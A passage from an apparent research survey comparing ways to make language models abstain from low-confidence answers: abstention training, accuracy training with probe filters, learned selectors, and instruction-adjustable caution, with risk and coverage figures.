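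Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the model only to answer correctly, then added a filter that withholds low-confidence answers. The best filter overall was a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, including Natural Questions without the Wikipedia pages. The table compares average risk when the probe is the filter.

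| Abstention training | Its own risk | Filter on the untrained model | Accuracy training, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (average of three versions) | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning teaches a model by example to say "I don't know", and UCPO uses reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining that changes during training. Each row of the table uses the coverage of the method in its first column, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Training for accuracy and then filtering resulted in risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning, 1.5 lower than TruthRL and 9.4 lower than UCPO.

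The two-step method's advantage over TruthRL depends on one model. Its risk was 5.1 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model of the three, but 0.3 points higher on the other two. Control over coverage is a stronger argument for the filter. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining moved its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, whereas adjusting a filter's threshold can produce any coverage.

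The filter needs care after accuracy training, which often made Llama's own confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it to the trained model.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also got clearer results from a filter. They tested one model, Qwen3 14B, on two sets of factual questions without passages, using confidence targets (τ) of 0.65 and 0.85. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. This is the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues on a different scale.

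The baseline prompted the original model to judge whether its proposed answer was true, then calibrated the resulting probability. The alternative was a learned selector, a version of the model trained on 8,000 question-answer pairs to tell right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Almost all the extra coverage came from the stricter target, where the baseline answered only two of 2,000 questions. At the more lenient target, coverage was about the same, but risk fell from 23.0% to 16.2%.

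The reinforcement learning runs gave no consistent gains, but Terven and colleagues trained each run on 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector. Their reinforcement learning method also compares several replies to the same question. If all of them are answers rather than abstentions, a higher target lowers every reward equally, so the model gets no signal that mistakes are now penalized more heavily. Terven and colleagues also did not train the model for accuracy before adding the selector, so their study supports the selector but does not test the full method of Zhang and colleagues.

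The selector also failed to transfer. On NQ-Open, a set of Google queries without their pages, 43.0% of its answers were wrong by exact matching. It scored better than the baseline but below zero, which is the score for always abstaining. Some of the answers counted as wrong were correct but worded differently from the reference, though correcting a sample of the labels did not bring the score above zero.

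### Adjustable caution inside the model

Abstention training may not have to lock a model into one level of coverage. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models on mathematics problems with instructions ranging from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses. Each instruction had its own score c for abstaining, from 0 to 0.8, while a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above c.

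Ordinary reinforcement learning with such a reward can make a model abstain every time. Once it almost never attempts an answer, training has almost no successes to reinforce. Arora and colleagues avoided this by maximising a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that stops producing right answers scores very poorly. This preserves the incentive to attempt an answer.

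On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of all problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 points. This is a much better trade-off than moving a reader's threshold gives, partly because the model guessed so often in the least cautious setting. If the model always answered in that setting, about a third of its answers under the most cautious instruction were still wrong, more than one would expect from a model that answers only when it is at least 80% sure.

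The same model could also adjust its caution on AbstentionBench, which was not part of its training. Its F1 for abstention, which balances missed abstentions against false ones, rose from 0.47 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. An ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.59. On mathematics, the method did better than applying a threshold to a model trained to state its confidence. Arora and colleagues did not compare it with accuracy training followed by a probe, so it is unclear which is better.

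### Filtering when the passage has no answer

Zhang and colleagues used factual questions without passages and left questions with retrieved texts to future work, so their results do not show that a filter can detect when a passage lacks the answer. Their filter learned to recognise facts that a model would get wrong. The v1 readers described earlier show that a confidence score can identify wrong answers fairly well and still miss most unanswerable questions.

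Their first step would not help on unanswerable questions either, because it gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for everything else, so every reply to such a question earns −1. In their formula, the whole reduction in risk has to come from distinguishing ability, because training cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one when no right answer exists.

A developer would therefore need to train the filter on passages that lack the answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained such a filter, a small network, on model components. Two of its three training datasets supplied texts, but it still let through about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.
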